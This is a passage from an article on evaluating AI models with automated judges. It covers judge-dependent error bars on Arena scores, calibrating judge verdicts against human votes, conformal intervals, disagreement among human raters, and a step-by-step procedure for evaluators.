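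Arena was reporting on its own product and has a commercial interest in the result because it sells evaluations to AI companies. Human scores later replace AutoEval scores, so Arena could easily reassure outsiders by keeping every original AutoEval score on display beside the later human score, including for models that developers chose to withdraw.

### Error intervals for estimated scores

The error bars on a judge-based score usually cover only sampling error, but the choice of judge can affect the score far more. On the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0% (±2 points) with one judge and 49.1% (±2.5) with another. Kargi and Salinas (2026) use this example in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* to argue for intervals that include the judge's disagreement with people.

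Eight automated judges each evaluated about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 models. On single battles, their kappa with the human votes was only 0.15–0.23, but their rank correlation with the human leaderboard was 0.87–0.98 because many individual errors averaged out. Ties also lowered kappa, because people called a tie in about 40% of battles and the judges often didn't. When a person and a judge both picked a winner, they agreed 72–78% of the time.

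The scores themselves were less accurate than the order, with an average error of 46 points. Strong models scored too high and weak ones too low, because the method counted every verdict as a full win however close the responses were. Kargi and Salinas replaced each verdict with a probability,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)),

where s is the difference between the judge's grades for the two responses and β comes from human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 and a difference of 0.4 gives 0.55. This reduced the average error to 18 points and hardly changed the order.

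Most of the improvement may come simply from treating the judge as uncertain. In a separate test, counting every win as 0.75 of a win, whatever the difference in grades, gave an average error of 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the fitted probabilities. But 0.75 was the best of several values tried, so an evaluator couldn't count on choosing it in advance.

They then built an interval for each new model using a method called split conformal prediction:

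1. Take a set of models that have both human and judge-based scores.
2. For each model, divide the size of the judge's error by the standard error of the judge-based score.
3. Put the results in order and find the value q that covers the desired share of them. With 27 models and a 90% target, this is the 26th smallest.
4. Give the new model an interval of q standard errors on either side of its judge-based score.

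For example, if q is 4 and the standard error is 10 points, the interval is the score plus or minus 40. The typical width in the experiment was 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge. Arena's top fifteen text models were within 34 points of each other in November 2026, so these intervals are too wide to rank them. A developer could still use them to judge whether a new model belongs near the top or in the middle.

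The method guarantees 90% coverage only if the judge's errors on the new model resemble its errors on the earlier ones. When Kargi and Salinas reused the same q on a newer set of Arena models, the intervals contained the human score only 71% of the time. Recalculating q from human scores in the newer set raised this to 94%. Even then, the guarantee is an average over models, so the intervals could miss the human score more often for the best models or for one developer's models.

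### When people disagree

These tests treat a human vote as the right answer, but people often disagree for good reasons. Norman and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) on this problem, called rating indeterminacy. If half the readers want a short condolence letter and half want a long one, neither choice is an error, so it makes little sense to score a judge against a single "correct" label.

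A judge's rate of agreement with human votes can be misleading when voters disagree with each other. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on every pair of outputs. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 70% of votes, the highest rate possible for a judge that must name a winner. Two randomly chosen voters agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the judge agrees with voters 12 points more often than they agree with each other. A reader who saw only the 70% might think the judge made many mistakes.

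Using the majority vote as the label would raise the judge's score to 100%, but it would hide how strongly people prefer each response, which the win rate depends on. It would also discard the votes of the minority, who may be the users a company cares about.

The objection is much weaker against the win rate, which measures only how often people choose each model's responses and doesn't require a correct answer to each comparison. An evaluator can also test a metric's calibration without correct answers. Among all the pairs for which the metric gives one response a 70% chance of being chosen, about 70% of votes should go to that response. One vote per pair is enough if there are many pairs.

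Calibration alone is too easy a test, because a metric that predicted 50% for every pair would pass whenever the models were evenly matched. The evaluator should check calibration separately for each model. If one model wins 70% of the votes, one vote per pair can't show whether 70% of people prefer its response on every pair, or everyone prefers its response on 70% of pairs and the other model's on the rest. The ordinary win rate is the same in both cases, but the mean log-odds differ, and so does the advice to a developer who could offer two styles. The evaluator needs several votes on at least some pairs to tell the cases apart.

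### A procedure for evaluators

The steps below put the cheap tests before the expensive ones, apart from the votes themselves, which every later step needs.

1. Write down whose preferences count, which prompts and opponents represent the intended use, how to count ties, and the smallest gap that would change the decision. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Collect new prompts from that use and generate fresh responses from every model, with the settings that users will get. Include the newest models and some that are close in quality.
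3. Have people vote without seeing the models' names or the metric's verdicts. Collect several votes on some of the pairs to measure how much people disagree.
4. Run the metric on the same pairs in both orders and repeat some of the runs. Also check its invariance and sensitivity with edits to the responses. Reject a metric that fails these tests.
5. For each model, subtract the human win rate from the metric's win rate. Compare these errors across models, and across topics and groups of voters if there are enough votes. If the metric disagrees with 20% of votes, 500 votes on each of two models give a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference between its errors on them. That is enough to detect strong favouritism, but too little to rule out a bias of a point or two.
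6. Report the metric's accuracy on pairs of models by size of gap, with the number of pairs in each group. Add kappa and rank correlation if readers expect them, but don't base the decision on them.
7. Use the human votes to correct each model's score, and publish intervals that include the metric's error as well as sampling noise. Where the gap is too small for the metric to resolve, collect more votes or call the models tied.
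8. Keep some prompts and voters in reserve, and test again when the judge, the users or the kinds of model change. If a developer has used the metric to choose or train a model, take that model's final score from votes that played no part in the choice.
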